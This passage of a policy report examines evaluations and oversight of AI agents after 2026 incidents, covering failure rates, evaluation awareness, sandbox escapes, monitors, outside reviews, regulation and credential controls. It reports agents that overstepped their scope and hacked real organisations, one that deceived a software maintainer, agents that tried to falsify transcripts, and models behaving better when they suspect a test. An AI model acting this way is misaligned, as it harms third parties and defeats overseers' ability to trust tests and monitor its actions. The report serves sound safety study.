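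Anthropic later found a seventh bad run, in transcripts that this review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, almost 3,000 times lower than the first figure. The rate fell because Anthropic had added training runs, tests unrelated to hacking and other records to the total, not because the models had behaved any better.

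The figures from AISI show the opposite problem, since the runs are relevant but few.

| Runs counted | Bad runs | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review | 6 | 141,006 | 0.004% |
| Anthropic's wider search | 7 | About 481 million | 0.0000015% |
| AISI, all models | 10 | 122 | 8% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 | 35 | 3% |

The 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from roughly 11% to 35%. Even that is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the runs were independent, but later agents reused accounts and other material that an earlier one left.

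The five other models in AISI's exercise had no bad runs, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. Nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%, which is higher than the rate AISI observed for Mythos 5. A model that failed as often as Mythos 5 would have had about a 12% chance of nine clean runs. The data therefore give little reason to prefer any one of these five models to Mythos 5, although the 44 runs together suggest that the group behaved better.

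A customer needs to know how often an agent fails in the customer's own kind of work. Neither 0.004% nor 21% is a good estimate of that, because both come from hacking exercises.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness can make a clean result weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use. If the model behaves well because it suspects that somebody is checking its alignment, the tester learns only how it behaves when it suspects a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear harmless in tests and act differently once deployed. A model could also do this without a secret plan if it learned in training that caution is rewarded in certain kinds of task.

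Suspicion of being tested has become much more common among models. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced it in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

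In the worst case, a model that passes all 3,000 runs suspects a test in 96% of them, always behaves well when suspicious, and is never suspicious in real use. Only the other 120 runs would then be informative, and the ceiling on its failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%, or up to 25,000 failures a day in a million daily sessions. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. A model that is just as suspicious in real use would presumably be just as careful there, and if a model ignores its suspicions, every run is informative. We can't tell which of these is true from the percentage of suspicious runs alone.

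Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as the maintainer of a public software project. When a model held back, they also examined the main reason given in its chain of thought.

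| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

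GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a clean result, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it saw practical obstacles. It might attack where an attack is easier, so its clean result is weak evidence that it is unwilling to attack.

The zero for Opus 5.5 is weak evidence for a different reason. The newer Claude models considered that they might be in an alignment evaluation far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Awareness of being tested and better training could both have contributed, although XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents a disagreement between AISI, which points to awareness, and Anthropic, which points to training. Anthropic has separate evidence that more alignment training reduces biased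 reasoning, but AISI's data can't show how much of the drop from 60% to almost nothing came from that.

Models can also suspect that their surroundings are fake without suspecting an alignment test, and this may make them behave worse. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so its 32% could overstate what it would do on the real internet. Still, such suspicion is a weaker reason to discount a failure than to discount a clean result. Mythos 5 attacked real people while calling them simulated, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects its surroundings are fake.

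AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 interviews and reports that experts disagree about whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave provide meaningful evidence.

### Experiments that change what the model believes

A direct way to measure how awareness of being tested affects a model is to change what it believes about the test and see whether its behaviour changes. OpenAI did this for tests in which an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, also compared the results with similar decisions in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests.

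That result is the opposite of what we would expect from models that behave well only when watched. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was meant to measure changed the results substantially, in one direction when the description was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. The gap between tests and use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

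This is good news for OpenAI's customers, because a model that misreads a test may look worse than it is. But clean results are less reassuring, because a model that correctly guesses what a test measures will tend to look better than it otherwise would. Newer models may guess correctly more often. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 the purpose of their exercise, it identified it as a test of alignment 45% of the time, and newer Claude models were much more likely to do so.

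peralice ran a smaller experiment on Anthropic's models, using a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When one added line told the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1 it went only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a couple of days' work. They are compatible with OpenAI's, because the added line revealed what the test measured as well as the fact that it was a test.

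Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated in most of peralice's other tempting environments, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task from a public benchmark. One task can't establish a pattern, but it suggests that a model with a clean result on obvious temptations may still cheat on work that nobody designed as a test of honesty.

Anthropic also looks inside the model for awareness of being tested, using tools that translate its internal activity into text. cheema reports from the system card that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, these tools linked a substantive choice to the model treating the situation as a test. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. This is stronger evidence than a passing remark in a chain of thought, but it doesn't show whether the choice was better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made. To find that out, Anthropic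 would have to suppress the awareness and rerun the test.

A model's beliefs about who is watching can also change what it admits. When Anthropic replayed the July incident and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might do real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. That rose to 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read. Models' answers were also a poor guide to their behaviour, as in Anthropic's other replays. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm real people.

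### Longer runs, groups and the live internet

A test can also miss harmful behavior because it is shorter than real use, even if the model treats the test as real. Anthropic's incidents unfolded over 10 to 34 hours. Mythos 5 had a plan within its first 70 actions but did not publish the malicious package until about action 1,400. Opus 4.7 worked on its permitted target for more than 1,800 actions before it found the real company. If Anthropic had stopped both runs after 1,000 actions, it would have recorded neither the publication nor the break-in.

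An early check could have been reassuring, because shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in about 88% of its answers to Anthropic's follow-up questions. By the time it published the package, that share had fallen to near zero.

Long runs also involve compaction, in which a summary replaces the model's earlier work because the full record no longer fits in its working text. A summary can drop a restriction or preserve a mistaken belief. Mythos 5's answers about real-world impact jumped from near zero to about 40% after its second compaction. Short tests end before compaction happens, so Järviniemi and colleagues started each exercise from a summary of earlier failures, which takes far fewer resources than running an agent for a day. But somebody has to invent that history, and the tested model did not choose the steps in it.

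Full-length tests are expensive but possible. At 24 hours each, 3,000 runs would take 30 days with 100 agents working at a time, or three days with 1,000. A large developer could afford that before a release. Checking the results is harder. The runs would produce more than eight years of agent activity, so the developer would need automated monitors to review it, and those monitors also miss some problems.

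Testing agents in groups multiplies the work required, because a thousand agents that share a network for a day provide only one independent result about group behaviour. But a customer who runs many agents on the same files may unintentionally let them communicate. Anthropic says it is adapting its evaluations to include several agents, impossible tasks and runs of thousands of steps.

The internet is the hardest part to reproduce. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident, then introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring before resuming most testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes were necessary, but the more a tester restricts or simulates the internet, the more clues a capable model has that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their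 replays of the July incident because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results.

### Does it matter that the safeguards were off?

Developers and testers can fairly object that the worst results come from systems the public never gets. AISI says that the configurations in its incident are not commercially available and that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. If a test without safeguards is poor evidence of how a product with safeguards would behave, then the 21% result misleads customers as much as a clean result from an easy test.

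There is fairly strong evidence that the safeguards in released products will greatly reduce hacking outside a model's scope. Anthropic's classifiers would have blocked its first three incidents almost immediately, because the instructions described an attack exercise. When Anthropic gave the classifiers only the models' actions, each one still flagged more than 40% of the turns in every record, and a single flagged turn is enough to end a session. OpenAI found that its product setup can cut attacks outside a model's scope by more than 99%.

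It is a weaker reason to expect fewer quiet failures in office work, because those failures may not look like hacking. Anthropic's automatic mode reviews actions of any kind, but it would have allowed most of the research model's actions. In limited replays, Mythos 5 often tried to work around that mode's blocks, though only in simple ways.

The objection also applies to only one stage of a model's life cycle. Researchers, evaluators and some partners work with models whose safeguards are reduced or absent, so for them a test with the safeguards off is the realistic one. AISI concludes that harm may come from agents in internal research or privileged-access settings as well as from misuse of public models. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its pre-release models without cyber safeguards. It has also added monitors that stop a test if a model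 probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

A clean record for the public product would not have protected the people affected in July. The maintainer Mythos 5 tried to deceive was not using the model, so the safeguards on Anthropic's products could not have helped.

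## What outside reviewers found and what governments require

Developers choose most of their own tests and decide whether the results are good enough. A delay costs them money, which is a clear reason to have someone else check. During 2026, outside reviewers gained much more access to the evidence, and governments got new powers over AI companies. Most of those powers apply only once a model goes on the market, and by then it may have been working online inside the company for weeks or months.

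### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's second Risk Report is 186 pages long and covers February to July 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which checks the report's argument about misalignment.

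Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers. It also claims that the faults it knows about should do little harm, that a severe unknown fault affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from unknown faults that appear only in certain situations is low. Its last defence is monitoring and other protections, which it considers likely to prevent a catastrophe in most cases, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model has a severe fault that affects all its behaviour.

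Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that catastrophic risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also saw examples, left out of the public version by Anthropic, that made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

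That becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. Once a model can cause a catastrophe, its developer needs good evidence about how the model tends to behave, and METR found that evidence inadequate. Anthropic has released two newer versions of Mythos since the report came out.

The rating also covers only catastrophes, so Anthropic could consistently rate this risk "low" after Claude models had broken into real organisations. A company deciding whether to give an agent the password to its accounts needs to know about much smaller harms, which the rating doesn't measure.

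Anthropic commented on the review before publication, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. In the Risk Report, Anthropic concedes part of METR's case, listing among the limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

METR had raised related concerns earlier in the year. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might weaken the alignment assessment. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic prepared changes after each review, and METR reviewed those too. So an outside reviewer can improve a developer's argument even without the power to demand changes.

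A fourth review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic found some of its failings itself. The August report disclosed a gap in Anthropic's classifiers against chemical and biological misuse that nobody had noticed for eleven months, and the company revised its earlier risk rating as a result. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same document, also discusses a case where agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failings, but an eleven-month gap is a good reason for outsiders to look too. The commentary notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust,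 a body that helps choose the company's board, could have requested an external review of the report but had not.

### How much reviewers get to see

Outside reviewers can find only what they are allowed to examine. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, they spent six days on site at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt, one of the investigators, they could examine how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, and almost all their data came from 7 to 13 July. They could not run the research model that had done most of the damage. Their agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope.

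The agreed dates excluded much of what matters for judging OpenAI's testing, including the warning signs in May and June and the attack on OpenAI's own network. The public account of those events therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. The findings about the agents' motives are much better supported, because the investigators could read the original chains of thought.

METR's investigation of the Claude incidents has broader terms. Anthropic announced in September that METR would have eight weeks, with an option to extend, and that it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. This wider access is promising, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December, about a month after the initial eight weeks would have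 ended.

METR has published one result from its wide access to Anthropic, on a different subject. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

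| Review | Time allowed | What reviewers could use | Control over publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, on the agents' behaviour | Six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts, mostly from one week | Redactions possible | August report |
| METR on Anthropic's misalignment argument | Unreported | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither | October review |
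| METR on automated research at Anthropic | Unreported | Private Risk Report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact, and removed most of the key evidence | November assessment |
| METR on the Claude incidents | Eight weeks, extendable | Wide range of transcripts; staff | Unreported | None found by early December |

Deeper access has therefore made METR's judgements better informed but harder for others to check. Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers could exploit details of a safeguard and competitors could use details of training. METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it, so readers at least know where they are relying on METR's word. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, had less of this problem. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies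 had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who took part in the investigation at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying safety claims, because companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Cotra wants reviewers to act like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and finding ways to test them. Publishing the evidence lets competing companies copy what works, allows other scientists to disagree, and exposes reviewers who are too friendly to the companies.

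METR's investigation at OpenAI met that standard fairly well, although METR published its methods but not its prompts. The November assessment of Anthropic did worse because readers could not see most of the strongest evidence, and giving reviewers more access won't fix that by itself.

### Whether METR is independent enough

Anthropic has gone further than separate reviews. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six evaluators work from Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. However, Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

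*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had already answered no in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the arrangement. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to decline an audit.

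The charge of dependence is serious, but METR's later conduct counts against the strongest version of it. Its October review bluntly criticised a company with the right to veto publication, and it took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A supervisor represents a state that can punish the bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. It can publish a warning, but it can't keep a model away from the internet or make Anthropic run another test. Six people also can't follow everything that thousands of agents do inside a large company. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, which would bring in more people with different ties. Hugging Face's policy chief,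 Irene Solaiman, says in EconoTimes that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release by agreement with the developers. AISI measures models' hacking skill on practice networks, attacks safeguards against biological misuse, and checks whether agents stay within their scope. It gets more access than customers do, including unreleased versions and models with their cyber safeguards turned off. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how OpenAI let AISI read a safety monitor's chain of thought while AISI looked for ways past the monitor.

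The same OpenAI post describes CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web for its user. CAISI had early access to the product and attacked it again after its release in July 2025. It found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a hijacking of the agent could control its session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

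Neither institute needed legal power to get that kind of result, because the fix was quick and OpenAI wanted it. If AISI or CAISI concluded that a model needed another month of testing, or should not be released at all, it could advise the developer to hold the model back but could not stop the release. Both institutes also depend on developers to give them models to test, so a company's staff can start using a model before either institute has seen it.

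### What European law covers

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The Next Web reported that month that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, including by attacking them in tests, and reduce any serious risks they find. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not require a licence or other official approval before release, but the European Commission can act against a model already on the market.

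The summer's incidents may become the first important test of these powers. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, after they had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts such tests as research.

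The exemption covers research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test in which agents break into real companies counts as real-world testing. The companies could reply that the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and that they meant these exercises to stay in simulation. On that reading, a developer that deliberately tests an agent online has more duties than one that puts it online by mistake.

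The exemption is also harder to apply to models that are already on sale, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, is a public product. However, the timing helps the companies because the incidents took place before the Commission's powers began in August, although the providers' duties had applied for a year. The outcome is hard to predict. If the companies win, the Act will do little to regulate the stage at which the most serious known incidents happened.

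### What US law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using a model inside the company and from a model getting around oversight. They must review those risks before they release a model or use it extensively themselves. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

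The law largely lets the developer decide what its framework contains and then requires the developer to follow it, so a vague framework is easy to follow. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, complains that Anthropic wrote, alongside its main safety policy, a weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out this complaint and Amodei's response, which defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when the science changes quickly, but it also makes it hard for a state to show that a company broke its own rules.

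SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

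The agents that tried to falsify their transcripts at OpenAI might meet that description. The early version of Opus 4.6 that entered a stranger's computer probably would not, because it hurt nobody and did not try to deceive Anthropic. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, far below the European maximum. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

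The main federal instrument is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Anthropic's summary, they pledged "to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

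The companies must therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. That order could work if the auditors spend the first month learning how each company operates. But a company could also meet the December deadline before anyone has decided what the auditor should check. The effect on testing will depend mostly on whether the January standards cover what a model may access during training, evaluation and staff use.

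| Rule or body | Covers internal use? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and US CAISI | Only if the developer shares the model | No |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | No approval needed beforehand; the Commission can restrict a model on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, mostly through the developer's own framework | No; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord | Depends on standards due in January 2027 | No; the commitments are voluntary |

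### Proposals to slow down and the charge of regulatory capture

Some people inside the companies want governments to do more. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The more than 1,000 signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's founders, but no chief executives, according to *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026).

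The letter calls for the means to slow down, not for an immediate pause. It addresses an obstacle to better testing, because a company that spends an extra month testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. If every leading developer had to wait, each would lose fewer customers by waiting.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that a law could require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and could let the government block risky training. It could also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

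The waiting period is most relevant to access because it would apply inside the company and before release. It would last 60 to 90 days, roughly one release cycle at OpenAI or Anthropic, and give outside testers far longer than the three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra. But the rule would cover only much stronger models and only their use in building successors, so a developer could still connect a slightly stronger model to its own email and source code on the first day.

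Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Large developers can afford auditors and resident evaluators more easily than new competitors can, so rules that look costly may benefit companies that already lead.

Anthropic's recent lobbying gives the suspicion some support. In October, Mowshowitz discussed a leaked draft bill from the company that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin objects that it would also have made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. Anthropic had also told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a statement it later walked back. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled both matters better, but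 pointed to its support for SB 53 and its decision to delay Mythos as sacrifices made for safety.

The charge fits the November plan less well than the leaked bill, because the plan would let the government block Anthropic's own training runs. Lawmakers could also exempt small companies, as California did by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks's objection is a good reason to examine who would pay for the rules and who would write the tests, but it is a weak argument against outside testing itself, since without it the same large companies would continue to judge their own results.

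## What adequate testing would require

Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI have adopted new rules since July, mostly in response to problems that month. The rules are mainly for training and hacking evaluations, but much of the reasoning also applies to a company that gives an agent access to its mailbox.

### Rules for dangerous tests

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that it also follows.

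By default, a hacking evaluation must run in a sandbox whose only outside connection goes to the model. The key for that connection stays outside the sandbox, where the agent can't read it. The partner has to verify this setup before every evaluation. In Anthropic's four incidents, another outside connection was open and nobody had noticed.

Before the evaluation starts, the partner should also have the model try to break the sandbox. The model first looks for weaknesses in the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the internet is off, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. This gives testers at least some idea of how strong the sandbox needs to be for that model.

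OpenAI uses its strongest models to run similar attacks on its own training environment. In October it reported that the models had found ways out of hardened virtual machines (software imitations of separate computers), new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. Anthropic recommends probing at length because a model that fails to escape in an afternoon may still escape in one of several thousand later runs.

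Partners must also confirm that each task has a solution, and AISI has added the same check. Removing impossible tasks makes a capability evaluation safer, but it leaves untested a situation that is common in office work, such as being asked for an invoice that the supplier never sent. Testers therefore also need some impossible tasks, run in a sealed environment where the model can report that it can't complete them.

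Every prompt should state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, and phrase limits as instructions. Anthropic's example is "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the sandbox and leaves the internet reachable. The statement becomes false in that case, and a model that believes it may mistake real websites for simulated ones.

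Finally, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and should end the exercise and alert a person if the model leaves its scope. Monitoring network traffic is important because a connection to a public address looks the same whatever the model believes. Anthropic's monitor blocks an out-of-scope action before the harness carries it out. Previously, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

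AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Its hacking exercises had lacked the fine-grained network controls that its other evaluations already used. It has also decided that testers should assume a capable model may exceed its remit, and should limit the possible damage in advance. After the incidents at AISI and Irregular, OpenAI promised to review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access, how those testers handle credentials, and what should make them stop a test.

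Anthropic's rules don't apply to customers who use a model with its safeguards on. At the end of August, the company was still writing separate rules for partners who use Mythos 5 for their own work without cyber safeguards.

### OpenAI's checks from training to release

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, cited in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In August OpenAI began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November it was monitoring all internal use with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The later rule is better because it depends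 on what a model can reach rather than on a guess about how dangerous it is.

The monitoring uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it writes. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, staff correctly traced an alert to the ExploitGym agents and let them continue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

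These arrangements were tested on 20 September, when an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but that it took two and a half hours to stop the job. The slow step was the decision to stop, which OpenAI has since automated for the clearest case. A training job now stops by itself if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet.

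OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that lets staff stop other jobs. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it also halts output if it fails. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring to protect against harm, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent it. Once staff start using a model for real work outside the sandbox, OpenAI relies more on alignment. It says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short, but it has not published a threshold for passing the review that comes before staff use a model.

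### What a safety case would add

A list of tests can leave a gap that nobody notices. In a safety case, a developer starts with the claim it wants to make, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each.

A safety case would have required more than the evidence OpenAI relied on when it restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July. The decision rested on the claim that agents could not reach the internet, and the evidence was that three attempts through the rebuilt package store had failed. A safety case would also have had to explain why the store had no other flaws, or why an unknown flaw would do little harm. OpenAI could not have shown that the store had no other flaws. To show that an unknown flaw would do little harm, it would have needed another barrier behind the store or a monitor on the evaluation, and it had no such monitor. Writing out the argument might have exposed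 the problem without any new tests.

OpenAI has published early guidelines for safety cases in training, which cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. It doubts that these safety cases can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity nobody has seen before. An engineer can test an aircraft wing beyond any load it will meet in flight, but a tester can't do the same with an agent because nobody has a complete list of the situations it will meet.

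Even so, a safety case lets people say in advance what would refute it. If a developer claims that a monitor will catch overreach before harm occurs, an outsider can plant violations and count how many the monitor misses. That would answer Cotra's complaint that companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove.

### Credentials that limit the damage

Many of the credentials in the summer's incidents were standing credentials, which keep working even when nobody needs them. Security engineers prefer credentials that expire quickly, grant limited access, can be revoked, and are logged when used.

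A short-lived credential might expire after 15 minutes, with the harness requesting a new one if the task is still running. Once it expires, a copy left in a file or on a message board is useless to the next agent that finds it. Expiry does little to stop an agent or a thief who uses the credential immediately, as the Binance thieves did.

The service that accepts a narrow credential (a bank, for example) should enforce the credential's limits itself, because an agent may be able to get around limits enforced by its own harness.

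Logs are useful only if each agent has its own identity. OpenAI's agents, for example, shared a credential, so a record of its use could not by itself show which agent had left a message. An assistant that uses a bookkeeper's login creates the same problem, because its payments appear under the bookkeeper's name.

Companies should measure how long an agent in the middle of a task can keep using a credential after it is revoked, because some services check credentials only when a session opens. OpenAI's stop system has a similar delay of up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store whether a job may run. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

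OpenAI has removed vulnerable shared services from its research systems and reduced permanent access privileges. Anthropic has cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to customer data or model weights, and it blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic did most of this work before the July incidents but had not extended it to evaluations run by outside partners, where the incidents happened.

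None of these ideas is specific to AI. The US standards agency, NIST, recommended in its 2020 guidance on zero-trust networks that organisations grant access one session at a time, with the least privilege the task needs. *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) reports that security experts also emphasise operational and identity controls. AISI advises organisations to require Cyber Essentials, the UK government's basic security certification, throughout their supply chains. But agents that got stuck have searched disks for other people's passwords, which ordinary software doesn't do. A company should therefore search the agent's environment for stray credentials before the agent starts work.

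### The invoice assistant in four stages

Suppose the company pays 20 bills a week, or about 1,000 a year. It could give the assistant access in four stages and require evidence before moving to the next stage. The figures in the table are illustrative, and a hospital or a bank would choose stricter ones.

| Access | Evidence needed to continue | Result that stops progress |
|---|---|---|
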